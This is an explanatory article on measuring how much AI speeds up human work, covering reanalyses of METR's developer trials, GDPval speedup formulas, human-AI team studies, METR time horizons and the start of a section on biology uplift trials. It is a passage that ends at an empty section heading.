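In October 2026, Lijo, an independent researcher, reanalysed METR's 246 issues using both summaries. The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated with a method Lijo chose because the trial had so few developers.

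| Summary | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the log scale | 18.8% slower (−0.2% to 41.6%) | 23.0% slower (0.8% to 50.0%) |
| Ratio of total hours | 24.0% slower (0.4% to 53.2%) | 33.7% slower (8.7% to 64.4%) |

The adjustment deals with bad luck in the coin tosses. Developers had forecast that the issues in the AI-allowed group would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. The AI-allowed issues were therefore probably a little harder to begin with. Becker's team corrected for this by fitting an equation:

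- log of actual time = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + d × log of forecast time without AI

The fitted value of b is about 0.172, and e^0.172 is 1.188, which gives the 18.8%. The correction is sound because developers made their forecasts before METR assigned the issues, so the assignment can't have influenced them. Becker and colleagues also reported the unadjusted figure of 34% in a footnote, but part of that figure comes from the extra difficulty of the issues rather than from AI, so the adjusted figures are the better guide.

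Choosing between 19% and 24% is harder. The gap comes mainly from the spread of the times, which was wider when AI was allowed. A few very slow issues raise total hours by more than they raise the average on the log scale. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the log-scale ratio converts to a ratio of average times like this, where 0.66 and 0.60 are the standard deviations of the log times with and without AI:

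- 1.188 × e^((0.66² − 0.60²) ÷ 2) = 1.23

That accounts for nearly all of the gap. Becker and colleagues defined their effect as a ratio of average times, but their equation estimates that ratio only if the spread is the same in both groups, so 24% is probably closer to the effect they defined. Lijo calls METR's choice defensible but recommends total hours, because managers want to know how many hours they saved. Each figure is well inside the other's interval, and according to all four headlines, AI did not save time.

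### Sixteen developers

The number of developers matters more than the choice of average. The fitted b of 0.172 has a standard error of about 0.080, and converting b plus or minus 1.96 standard errors into percentages gives METR's interval of about 2% to 39%. Lijo's method recalculates the result 16 times, leaving out a different developer each time, and estimates the uncertainty from the variation. Its interval for the same 18.8% estimate just includes zero. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, a more common method gave intervals that were too narrow.

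METR randomized by issue rather than by developer. Becker and colleagues argue that the confidence interval need not account for differences between developers if the question is how AI affected these 16 people on this sort of work. It should if the 16 stand in for experienced open-source developers in general. Becker's team tried several methods that account for these differences. Most gave similar intervals, and one gave a somewhat wider one.

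The trial was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Lijo calculates that it had an 80% chance of detecting a change in time of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers. So the data are weak evidence that AI slowed experienced developers as a group, but fairly strong evidence that it did not give them the 24% saving they expected, since the largest saving in any of the table's intervals is 0.2%.

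The 16 developers were also not a random sample. People who depended heavily on AI had a reason to refuse, since they would have had to do about half their work without it. No one raised this objection with Becker's team during recruitment, but one developer later said they probably wouldn't take part again for that reason. In METR's second trial, many developers felt the same way.

### The share of issues that AI helped with

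AI may have sped up work on some issues even though it slowed developers down on average. The trial can't show with any precision how often AI helped, because developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it.

Suppose three issues took 30, 60 and 90 minutes without AI, and three similar issues took 40, 70 and 100 minutes with it. The average rose from 60 minutes to 70. AI may have added ten minutes to every issue. But the same times would result if AI cut the 60-minute issue to 40 minutes and the 90-minute issue to 70, and raised the 30-minute issue to 100. In that case, AI helped with two issues out of three.

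Statisticians can work out the highest and lowest shares that would fit. At any given number of minutes, they compare the share of issues finished within that time in each group:

- lowest possible share helped = the largest lead that the AI group ever has
- highest possible share helped = 100% minus the largest lead that the no-AI group ever has

In the example, the AI group has at no point finished a larger fraction of its issues than the no-AI group, so the lowest share is zero. At 30 minutes, the no-AI group has finished a third of its issues and the AI group has finished none, so the highest share is two thirds.

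Lijo applied these limits, known as Makarov bounds, to METR's data, after dividing each issue's time by its forecast so that long and short issues were comparable. AI could have helped with anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of issues. At the high end, it saved some time on most issues and added a lot of time to the rest, while at the low end it slowed down nearly all of them. The range doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from having only 246 issues.

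The extremes are unlikely, since they require an odd pairing of times with and without AI. AI did not slow developers down on the issues where they expected it to help most, which suggests that it did help with a fair number of them. But to narrow the range much, a researcher would have to assume something about how long each issue would have taken under the other condition. METR's estimate that AI slowed down three-quarters of the developers compares each person's average times on about 15 issues, so it doesn't show how AI affected any single issue.

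### Early-2025 models

Developers finished most of the issues in February and March 2025. In the recordings, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on more than half of the AI-allowed issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about a quarter. Critics objected that newer models would do better. Becker and colleagues had ruled out old models as the cause of the slowdown, because these were among the best available at the time. But they did not claim that the result would last, and wrote that more reliable or faster AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects. They also wrote that the slowdown might not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

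By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though its second trial gave only weak evidence of how much. The finding that AI made work 19% or 24% slower applies to experienced maintainers of large, mature projects using early-2025 tools. It is out of date for the coding agents available in late 2026.

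## METR's second trial: developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing as tools improved. The procedure was the same, but the trial was larger, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

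In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Output per hour, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
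| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the second trial's intervals include zero, so neither group's result reliably shows that AI saved time. The evidence for a change since the first trial is a little stronger. The time ratio fell by 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of 5% to 50% for the drop. But the later figure leaves out six of the original 16 developers, and the tasks were different. METR had suggested that AI might help more on small new projects. The new developers, some of whom worked on such projects, saved less time than the returning ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

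By April 2026 people were repeating the 18% figure as a finding, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that called it an 18% productivity boost. The figure is a reduction in time, it comes from ten people, and METR had warned readers not to rely on it. METR is more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR states that recent models speed developers up materially, but also calls the trial method "now unreliable".

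### Missing people and missing tasks

During 2025, agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers, and more of them told METR (2026) that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. One participant compared working by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. The trial therefore included too few of the developers who expected the most from AI. If those developers were right about how much AI helped them, the measured time saving is too small.

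Some developers who joined the trial kept certain tasks out of it. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If such an issue were assigned to be done without AI, the developer would spend 18 extra hours on it. METR would pay $900 for those hours at the new rate, compared with $2,700 at the old one, so the pay cut probably made the problem worse, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

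Held-back tasks also make the measured time saving too small. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40.

| Tasks the developer enters | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 | 730 | 27% |
| Eight, without two of the high-gain tasks | 800 | 650 | 19% |
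| Six, without any of the high-gain tasks | 600 | 570 | 5% |

Random assignment works properly in all three rows. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 5%.

This bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, they predicted the size of the gain poorly but were better at predicting which tasks would benefit. If they had been unable to predict this at all, the tasks they held back would have been much like the others, and leaving them out would not have biased the estimate.

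### Unfinished tasks, uneven quality and several agents at once

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up when the work was going slowly, the times recorded without AI come mostly from easier tasks, which makes the time saved by AI look too small. Adjusting for developers' forecasts corrects for this if the abandoned tasks were expected to be long, but not if they turned out to be much harder than forecast.

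Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Comparing completion times therefore understates the gain from AI if it led them to add useful tests, and overstates the gain if they accepted worse code from it.

Agents made the recorded task times unreliable. A developer would often start an agent on one task and do something unrelated while it ran. If the agent ran for 50 minutes and needed 15 minutes of the developer's attention, recording 50 minutes would make AI look slower than it was, while recording 15 would leave out any time lost in switching between tasks and make AI look faster.

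The one-task-at-a-time design may also miss a benefit of agents, because it leaves out whatever people gain by working on several tasks at once. METR analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff and found that the person with the largest estimated time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. A sample of seven can't show that running more agents caused the larger saving, and some of the extra work may have been worth little.

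METR considered refusals and held-back tasks the most serious of these problems, and concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on AI's true effect. That is likely but not certain, because the errors in quality and timing could bias the estimates in either direction. Some developers also chose different kinds of task once they had agents, so even an accurate measure of time might not show how much more valuable their work became.

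### An outside search for larger effects

In March 2026, the blogger TFD used METR's published data to check whether AI helped much more with some tasks or developers than with others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, after adjusting for how long developers had expected each task to take without AI.

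TFD then separated the tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. AI saved 12% on those tasks and 5% on the rest. In another model, which let the effect vary by developer, the average saving was 7% and the largest was 25%.

These results fit METR's account only loosely. The 12% suggests that developers had some idea where AI would help, and so that the tasks they held back would have shown larger savings. But TFD did not calculate how uncertain the estimates were, and chose the one-hour cut-off after finding that it gave a bigger difference between the two sets of tasks. The 25% is the highest of many estimates, so it is probably partly due to luck, although the model reduces this effect by pulling each developer's estimate towards the average.

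TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were absent:

1. For missing tasks, TFD added the 7-point difference between the two sets of tasks to the overall 6%, which gives 13%. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%.
2. For missing developers, TFD started from the largest individual saving, 25%, and added the same 7 points, which gives 32%. The average of 25% and 32% is 28.5%.
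3. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. TFD's published figure is 20%.

TFD says that this cannot truly correct for selection, that the inputs deliberately favor large savings, and that the 20% is not a best guess. The assumption that half the tasks are missing is also hard to justify, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks they held back. METR thinks selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

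How much it limits the bias depends on how long the missing tasks are:

- true saving = (1 − m) × measured saving + m × saving on the missing tasks

Here m is the missing tasks' share of the hours all the work would take without AI. If the measured saving is 6% and a fifth of the hours are missing, the true saving is 15% if AI halves the time on the missing tasks, and at most 25% even if AI does them instantly. But a few long tasks can account for most of the hours. Suppose a developer enters nine two-hour tasks and holds back one 20-hour task that AI could finish in two hours. The missing task is only one of ten, but it accounts for 53% of the hours. The trial would measure a saving of 6%, while the true saving would be 50%.

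Nobody knows how long the tasks developers held back from METR's trial would have taken. METR could have narrowed the range by asking developers to list those tasks and forecast how long each would take, even if they refused to do them without AI.

### What could replace the trial

METR listed several other ways to measure AI's effect on developers. Each of the four below eases part of the problem but has its own drawback.

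| Design | What it eases | What it worsens or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial, possibly with higher pay | Refusals and held-back tasks | Little room for long tasks |
| Set tasks chosen by researchers | Held-back tasks and uneven quality | Tasks may not resemble people's real work |
| Random assignment by developer | Some held-back tasks | More refusals and less precise results |
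| Observational data | Refusals and unfinished tasks | No measured time without AI |

More people might agree to work without AI for a few days than for several months, especially if they were paid more. But a short trial can't include the 20-hour tasks that developers were withholding. Its participants would also have just stopped using AI and may be out of practice at working without it, which would inflate the measured gain.

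If researchers set the tasks, developers can't hold back the ones best suited to AI, and the researchers can judge all the finished work by one standard. But set tasks give up the main advantage of METR's first design, which tested people on code they already knew. Familiarity with the code seemed to be one reason AI slowed those developers down, so set tasks on unfamiliar code would probably show a larger gain than their ordinary work. People who dislike working without AI could also still refuse to join.

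METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers with AI could then run several agents at once, and researchers could compare a whole week's output without timing each task. But developers who already refuse to do half of their work without AI are even less likely to join a study that might require them to do all of it without AI, and those assigned to the no-AI group may drop out.

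Randomising by developer also requires more people. When METR randomises by task, each developer provides times both with and without AI, so differences between fast and slow developers largely cancel out, which doesn't happen when it randomises by developer. If such differences account for 30% of the variation in times that forecasts leave unexplained, 800 tasks from 57 developers would be only about as informative as 160 tasks from 160 different people.

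Observational studies avoid refusals because people keep working as they like, but researchers must then estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. For its transcript analysis, METR had OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful output. METR divided the time staff spent into ten-minute blocks and counted each block once, however many agents were running, which partly solves the timing problem.

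The estimates of unaided time were much less reliable. METR checked them against 34 human estimates, and they were typically off by a factor of two to three, and usually too long. People also used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, which made up 47% of one staff member's estimated unaided time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also used AI models to estimate unaided time, treats its result as an upper bound because engineers would have built less or built something different without AI.

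Transcripts therefore tend to overstate the gain, while a trial that loses its most enthusiastic AI users tends to understate it. The true gain for either group could still be outside the range between METR's two results, because the transcripts came from seven METR employees and the trial data from 57 open-source developers.

Researchers can also compare firms that adopt AI at different times, as Chen and Stratton did. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it needs firms that have not yet adopted it, and those become scarcer and less typical as AI spreads.

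METR's list also includes questionnaires and tests of what agents can do alone. Questionnaires cost little, but the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. Tests of agents need no human control group, but an agent can pass them without producing useful work. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues.

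### A control group with an older model

METR has since tried a design in which everyone has AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

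This design avoids several of the earlier problems because nobody has to work by hand, nobody can hold back a task, and everyone's result is on the same scale. Because METR counted active human hours, participants did not have to decide whether to include time when an agent was working alone. But the baseline is now another AI model. The 1.8 is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, and the speedup over no AI could be much larger. To calculate that, METR would also need the speedup from Opus 4.6 over working by hand on the same job, which requires the kind of control group that developers had refused to join.

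The size of the speedup may also depend on how much improvement the researchers count as finishing. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 took five hours to get 90% of their final improvement and three more hours to get the rest. If people with Fable 5 reached the same 90% mark after four hours and the same final level after 4.4, the speedup would be 1.25 times at the 90% mark and 1.8 times at the final level. The pilot also covers only one task, and a task on which both models do well, or both fail, could show no difference between them.

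## OpenAI's GDPval: experts alone, models alone, and experts checking models

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, compares AI models with people working by hand, whereas METR's pilot used an older model as the baseline. OpenAI had experienced professionals and AI models do the same tasks separately, then asked other professionals whose work was better. Nobody in the comparison worked with AI, so any figure for the time these models would save an expert is calculated, not measured.

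### How experts and models compete

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The work in these occupations is mostly digital, and they include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these jobs wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the results below come from the 220 that OpenAI published.

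Other experts in the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model tried each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the time, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 did so in about 39%.

The human baseline for each task is one person's work, and graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The tasks also suit AI in one respect, because each request contains everything needed to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on a company's own software, conversations with coworkers or unwritten knowledge. When they cut the requests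 to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

### From 100 times to 1.12 times

OpenAI announced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that leading models could complete these tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It added that this counts only the model's running time and the price of using it, not human oversight. On that basis, the paper reports that GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. The measure ignores the quality of the work, and GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, scored higher on it, at 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper.

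Patwardhan and colleagues then worked out what happens if an expert has to check the draft. They used four averages:

- H, the time an expert takes to do the task alone: 404 minutes
- R, the time an expert takes to review a draft: 109 minutes
- M, the time GPT-5 takes to write a draft: about 4.5 minutes (404 ÷ 90)
- w, the share of drafts that are good enough to use: 39%

In the simplest workflow, the expert asks for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if it falls short:

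- speedup with one try = H ÷ (M + R + (1 − w) × H)
- 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 404 ÷ 360 = 1.12

The expert can also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. If every draft has the same 39% chance, that takes 1 ÷ 0.39 = 2.56 drafts on average:

- speedup with repeated tries = H ÷ ((M + R) ÷ w)
- 404 ÷ (113.5 ÷ 0.39) = 404 ÷ 291 = 1.39

These equal time savings of 11% and 28%. In both workflows, an expert saves time only if w is above (M + R) ÷ H, which is 28% here. GPT-4o's w was 12.5%, so using it would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their usual speed with one try and 0.46 times with repeated tries.

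Even a perfect model would make this workflow only 3.56 times as fast as an expert working alone (404 ÷ 113.5), far short of 100 times. If w were 100%, the expert would never redo anything but would still spend 109 minutes reading each draft and 4.5 minutes waiting for it. With instant drafts, the limit would be 3.7. Lijo describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole.

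### How firm the 1.12 is

Estimates of GPT-5's speedup vary widely, mostly depending on what happens to a rejected draft. Patwardhan and colleagues assume the expert discards it and starts again. Lijo lets the time needed to fix it range from zero to that of a full redo, which gives a speedup of between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

The researchers asked another group of experts how bad GPT-5's losing drafts were. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the draft was usable but the human's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". If the expert redid only those drafts, about 18% of all tasks would need redoing instead of 61%, and the speedup would be 2.2 times. The final work would then be a little worse on average than the expert's own, so the speedup would no longer compare work of equal quality.

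The table shows how the result moves when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | One try, then redo | Limit with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.12 | 3.6 |
| Expert redoes only "bad" or "catastrophic" drafts | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| Someone also reviews the expert's own work for 109 minutes | 1.20 | 4.5 |
| Expert spends 30 minutes writing the request | 1.04 | 2.8 |
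| Tasks take 569 minutes by hand | 1.24 | 5.0 |

The 109 minutes is the time a grader took to compare products on a task that was new to them. A professional who had commissioned the draft would know the background and might need less time. But graders only had to say which product was better, and finding every wrong figure in a spreadsheet before it goes to a client could take longer. At many firms a supervisor would also check the human's work, and the published calculation leaves out that check.

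It also leaves out the time needed to write the request, which experts doing their own work don't have to explain to anyone. The GDPval task writers had already written detailed requests, and the detail helped the model.

The 404-minute figure is less certain than it looks. The experts reported their own times and reviewers corrected the ones that seemed wrong, but no one timed the work. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks. The last row of the table uses that average. The median is 5 hours. For a task of that length, with the same review time and score, the one-try speedup is 1.01, so the expert would save almost no time.

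Patwardhan and colleagues write their formula task by task, but their published results follow from the overall averages. This distorts the speedup because win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on a 100-minute task and 20% of the time on a 700-minute task. Based on the averages (400 minutes and 40%), the expert would expect to spend 240 minutes per task redoing work, but the true average is 300. With the same review time, the speedup falls from 1.13 to 0.97, so the expert would be slightly slower with the model than without it.

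The 1.39 figure has a similar weakness. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so repeated tries help less than the formula suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula also errs in the other direction, because a person would improve the request after each failure and review the next draft faster.

### What a higher score changes

Scores have risen a lot since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a score of 70.9% for that model in December 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), also from OpenAI, reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. The next table repeats the calculation with OpenAI's scores, keeping review at 109 minutes and drafting at 4.5 minutes.

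| Score | Model | Minutes spent redoing, per task | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0% | GPT-5 | 246 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 70.9% | GPT-5.2 | 118 | 1.75 | 2.52 |
| 84.9% | GPT-5.5 | 61 | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| 100% | None | 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

A higher score reduces only the time spent redoing failures. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, that time fell by three-quarters, and review rose from less than a third of the expert's total time to nearly two-thirds. Another 15 points could raise the one-try speedup from 2.3 to at most 3.6. After that, experts could go faster only by reviewing more quickly or reviewing less of the work.

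These scores count ties as successes. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of drafts rated better than the expert's, but the 39% they use for GPT-5 seems to include ties, because OpenAI later listed GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins or ties and 35.5% for clear wins. Counting only clear wins would lower GPT-5's one-try speedup slightly, from 1.12 to 1.08. GPT-5.2 won outright only 49.8% of the time, so its speedup would fall more, from 1.75 to 1.28. Including ties makes more sense here, since a draft as good as the expert's own doesn't need redoing, but two scores are comparable only if both count ties the same way.

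Newer models may also be slower. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as an expert, compared with 90 times for GPT-5. If the expert's time is still 404 minutes, a draft could take up to 37 minutes. Counting that wait as the expert's time cuts the one-try speedup from 1.75 to 1.53 and lowers the limit to 2.8. An expert who does something else while the model works loses much less time.

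Review time could fall as models improve, but probably slowly. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each additional minute is slightly less likely to find an error. Under this assumption, a sensible reviewer saves the same number of minutes each time the error rate falls tenfold, so going from 90% to 99% correct saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%.

OpenAI has since moved away from the human baseline. In July 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) had no wins-or-ties score against experts. It instead gave scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, compared with 1,760 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

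On GDPval-AA, a panel of judges compares models' work with that of other models. Artificial Analysis sets one DeepSeek model at 1,600 to fix the Elo scale (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1,866 (*GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*). Patwardhan and colleagues had expected to replace the human baseline with stronger models at some point, because a score against a fixed human eventually stops distinguishing between good models. But an Elo rating can't be used in the formula above, because it doesn't estimate how often an expert would accept the draft.

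A high score against experts also doesn't mean a model can do a particular employer's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. GDPval uses a different standard, under which a draft only has to match one other person's attempt.

### Human alone, AI alone, or the better of the two

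GDPval scores the model alone against the expert alone and calculates a speed for the expert checking the model's work, but it doesn't measure the quality of their combined work. Other researchers have measured that, and their findings depend on whether they compare the combination with the human alone, the AI alone, or whichever did better.

Each comparison suits a different decision. A hospital considering giving its doctors a chatbot needs to know whether they do better with it than without it. If it is considering letting the chatbot answer by itself, it needs to know what the doctor adds, so the baseline is the AI alone. An organisation that could use either people or AI alone needs the combination to beat the better of the two, which is the strictest test.

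Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Using the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but always accepting its answer would have improved it by 18.

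When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. For example, in a test of identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

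There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues use the results to decide whether the human or the AI did better alone, and in a small experiment that depends partly on luck, so the baseline is probably a little too high. About nine in ten of the effects come from decision tasks, such as choosing a label or a diagnosis, rather than creative tasks. The estimate for creative tasks was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the AI systems were also much weaker than a 2026 chatbot and did only one narrow job.

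Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran two trials with doctors and GPT-4 that show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases. Half had GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 therefore made little difference compared with the baseline of doctors alone, but the doctors who used it scored well below the baseline of GPT-4 alone.

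The second trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), tested 92 doctors on what to do next for a patient, which often has no single right answer. This time GPT-4 did help, and doctors who had it scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so a study of speed alone would have found only that GPT-4 slowed them down. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 on its own, so the trial can't show that they added anything to it.

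"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name for this baseline, because a good deal of human skill went into GPT-4's score. Doctors had written the cases up in full, with the relevant findings already selected, and the researchers had worked on the prompt. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without that help in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Participants often left out details the model needed, or didn't take up a correct suggestion.

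So the score of an AI alone is a fair baseline only if somebody will prepare its input as well as the researchers did. Where that is true, as with GDPval's complete requests, the expert's review is what has to justify itself. The GDPval numbers allow a rough test. Suppose a firm sends out drafts unreviewed, and compare that with the one-try workflow:

- cost of reviewing, per task = 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes
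- cost of not reviewing, per task = (1 − w) × the average cost of sending out a draft worse than the expert's
- reviewing pays if that average cost is above 109 ÷ (1 − w) + 404 minutes

For GPT-5 the threshold is 583 minutes (almost ten hours). For GPT-5.5 it is about 1,126 minutes (nearly 19 hours), because a reviewer has to read more than six drafts to find one worth redoing. This is the break-even cost of an error again, applied to the checking instead of the tool. Most of GPT-5's losing drafts were usable, and the loss from using one would have been worth far less than ten hours of work, but a harmful diagnosis or a fraudulent recommendation could do far more damage. These averages make it hard to justify checking every draft, but checking none is also hard to justify because about 3% of the losing drafts were catastrophic. A firm would do better to review the kinds of task where a mistake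 is expensive. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft, which GDPval did not test.

### Whose hours a time horizon counts

Some researchers use human time to describe a model's ability without any human working alongside it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. The length is how long people take. They calculated it in three steps:

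1. Skilled people did the tasks, mostly in software, and METR recorded how long each successful attempt took.
2. AI agents tried the same tasks several times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fitted a curve of the model's success rate against the human time and read off the time at which it crosses 50%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in METR's first developer trial, had a horizon of a little under an hour, and about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Neither figure measures how long the model itself worked, which could be much shorter.

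The hours in METR's time horizons are based on testers who had about five years of relevant experience on average but were new to the task. Someone who had maintained the same code for years could be several times faster. If newcomers need two hours for tasks that a maintainer does in 40 minutes, a model that completes half of those tasks has a horizon of two hours measured against the newcomers and 40 minutes measured against the maintainer. As long as that ratio is the same for short and long tasks, the choice of person changes the level of the horizon but not how fast it grows from one model to the next. Forecasts that depend on the growth rate are therefore safer than statements such as "this model can do a day's work".

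Failed attempts are another complication, as they were in the Copilot and Figma trials. METR took the geometric mean of only the successful times. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and two give up after eight hours each. The recorded length is √(2 × 3), about 2.4 hours, although the four people worked 21 hours in total, or 10.5 per success. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter, so the model's horizon also looks shorter than if METR had counted all the hours. METR also had no successful human timing for 21 of its 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

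A seven-hour task in GDPval is hard to equate with a seven-hour task in METR's set, because GDPval's experts reported the time for their own kind of work, often a job they had done, while METR timed its testers on other people's problems.

Newer time horizons are uncertain for reasons besides human timings. METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, an updated set of tasks, depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat problems in the runs.

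A model with a time horizon of two hours may save a person much less than two hours per task. Suppose it completes half of all tasks that take a person two hours, and that reviewing an attempt takes 27% of the time needed to do the work, as it did in GDPval. The person spends 32 minutes on review and, on average, another 60 redoing the tasks that failed. That is 92 minutes instead of 120, a speedup of 1.3 times. If the person already knows the code and could have done the job in 40 minutes, using the model would be slower, at an average of 52 minutes, with 32 spent on review and 20 on redoing failed work.

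## Biology trials in which the control group has only the internet

GDPval scores and time horizons measure how well a model does useful work, but AI developers also want to know how much a model could help someone do harm. In biology, they test this by comparing people who use a model with a control group that has only the internet. Knowledge that helps a scientist develop a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon, and language models learn much of it from their training data. But a model's correct answer to an alarming question adds nothing if a web search gives the same answer. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) therefore sets out the principle behind most of these trials, which is to measure the risk from AI by how much it improves on existing resources, chiefly the internet.

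The results feed into decisions about releasing models. Anthropic applies stronger safeguards to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to test for this kind of misuse. Six of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were about biology.

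### Two early trials that found little

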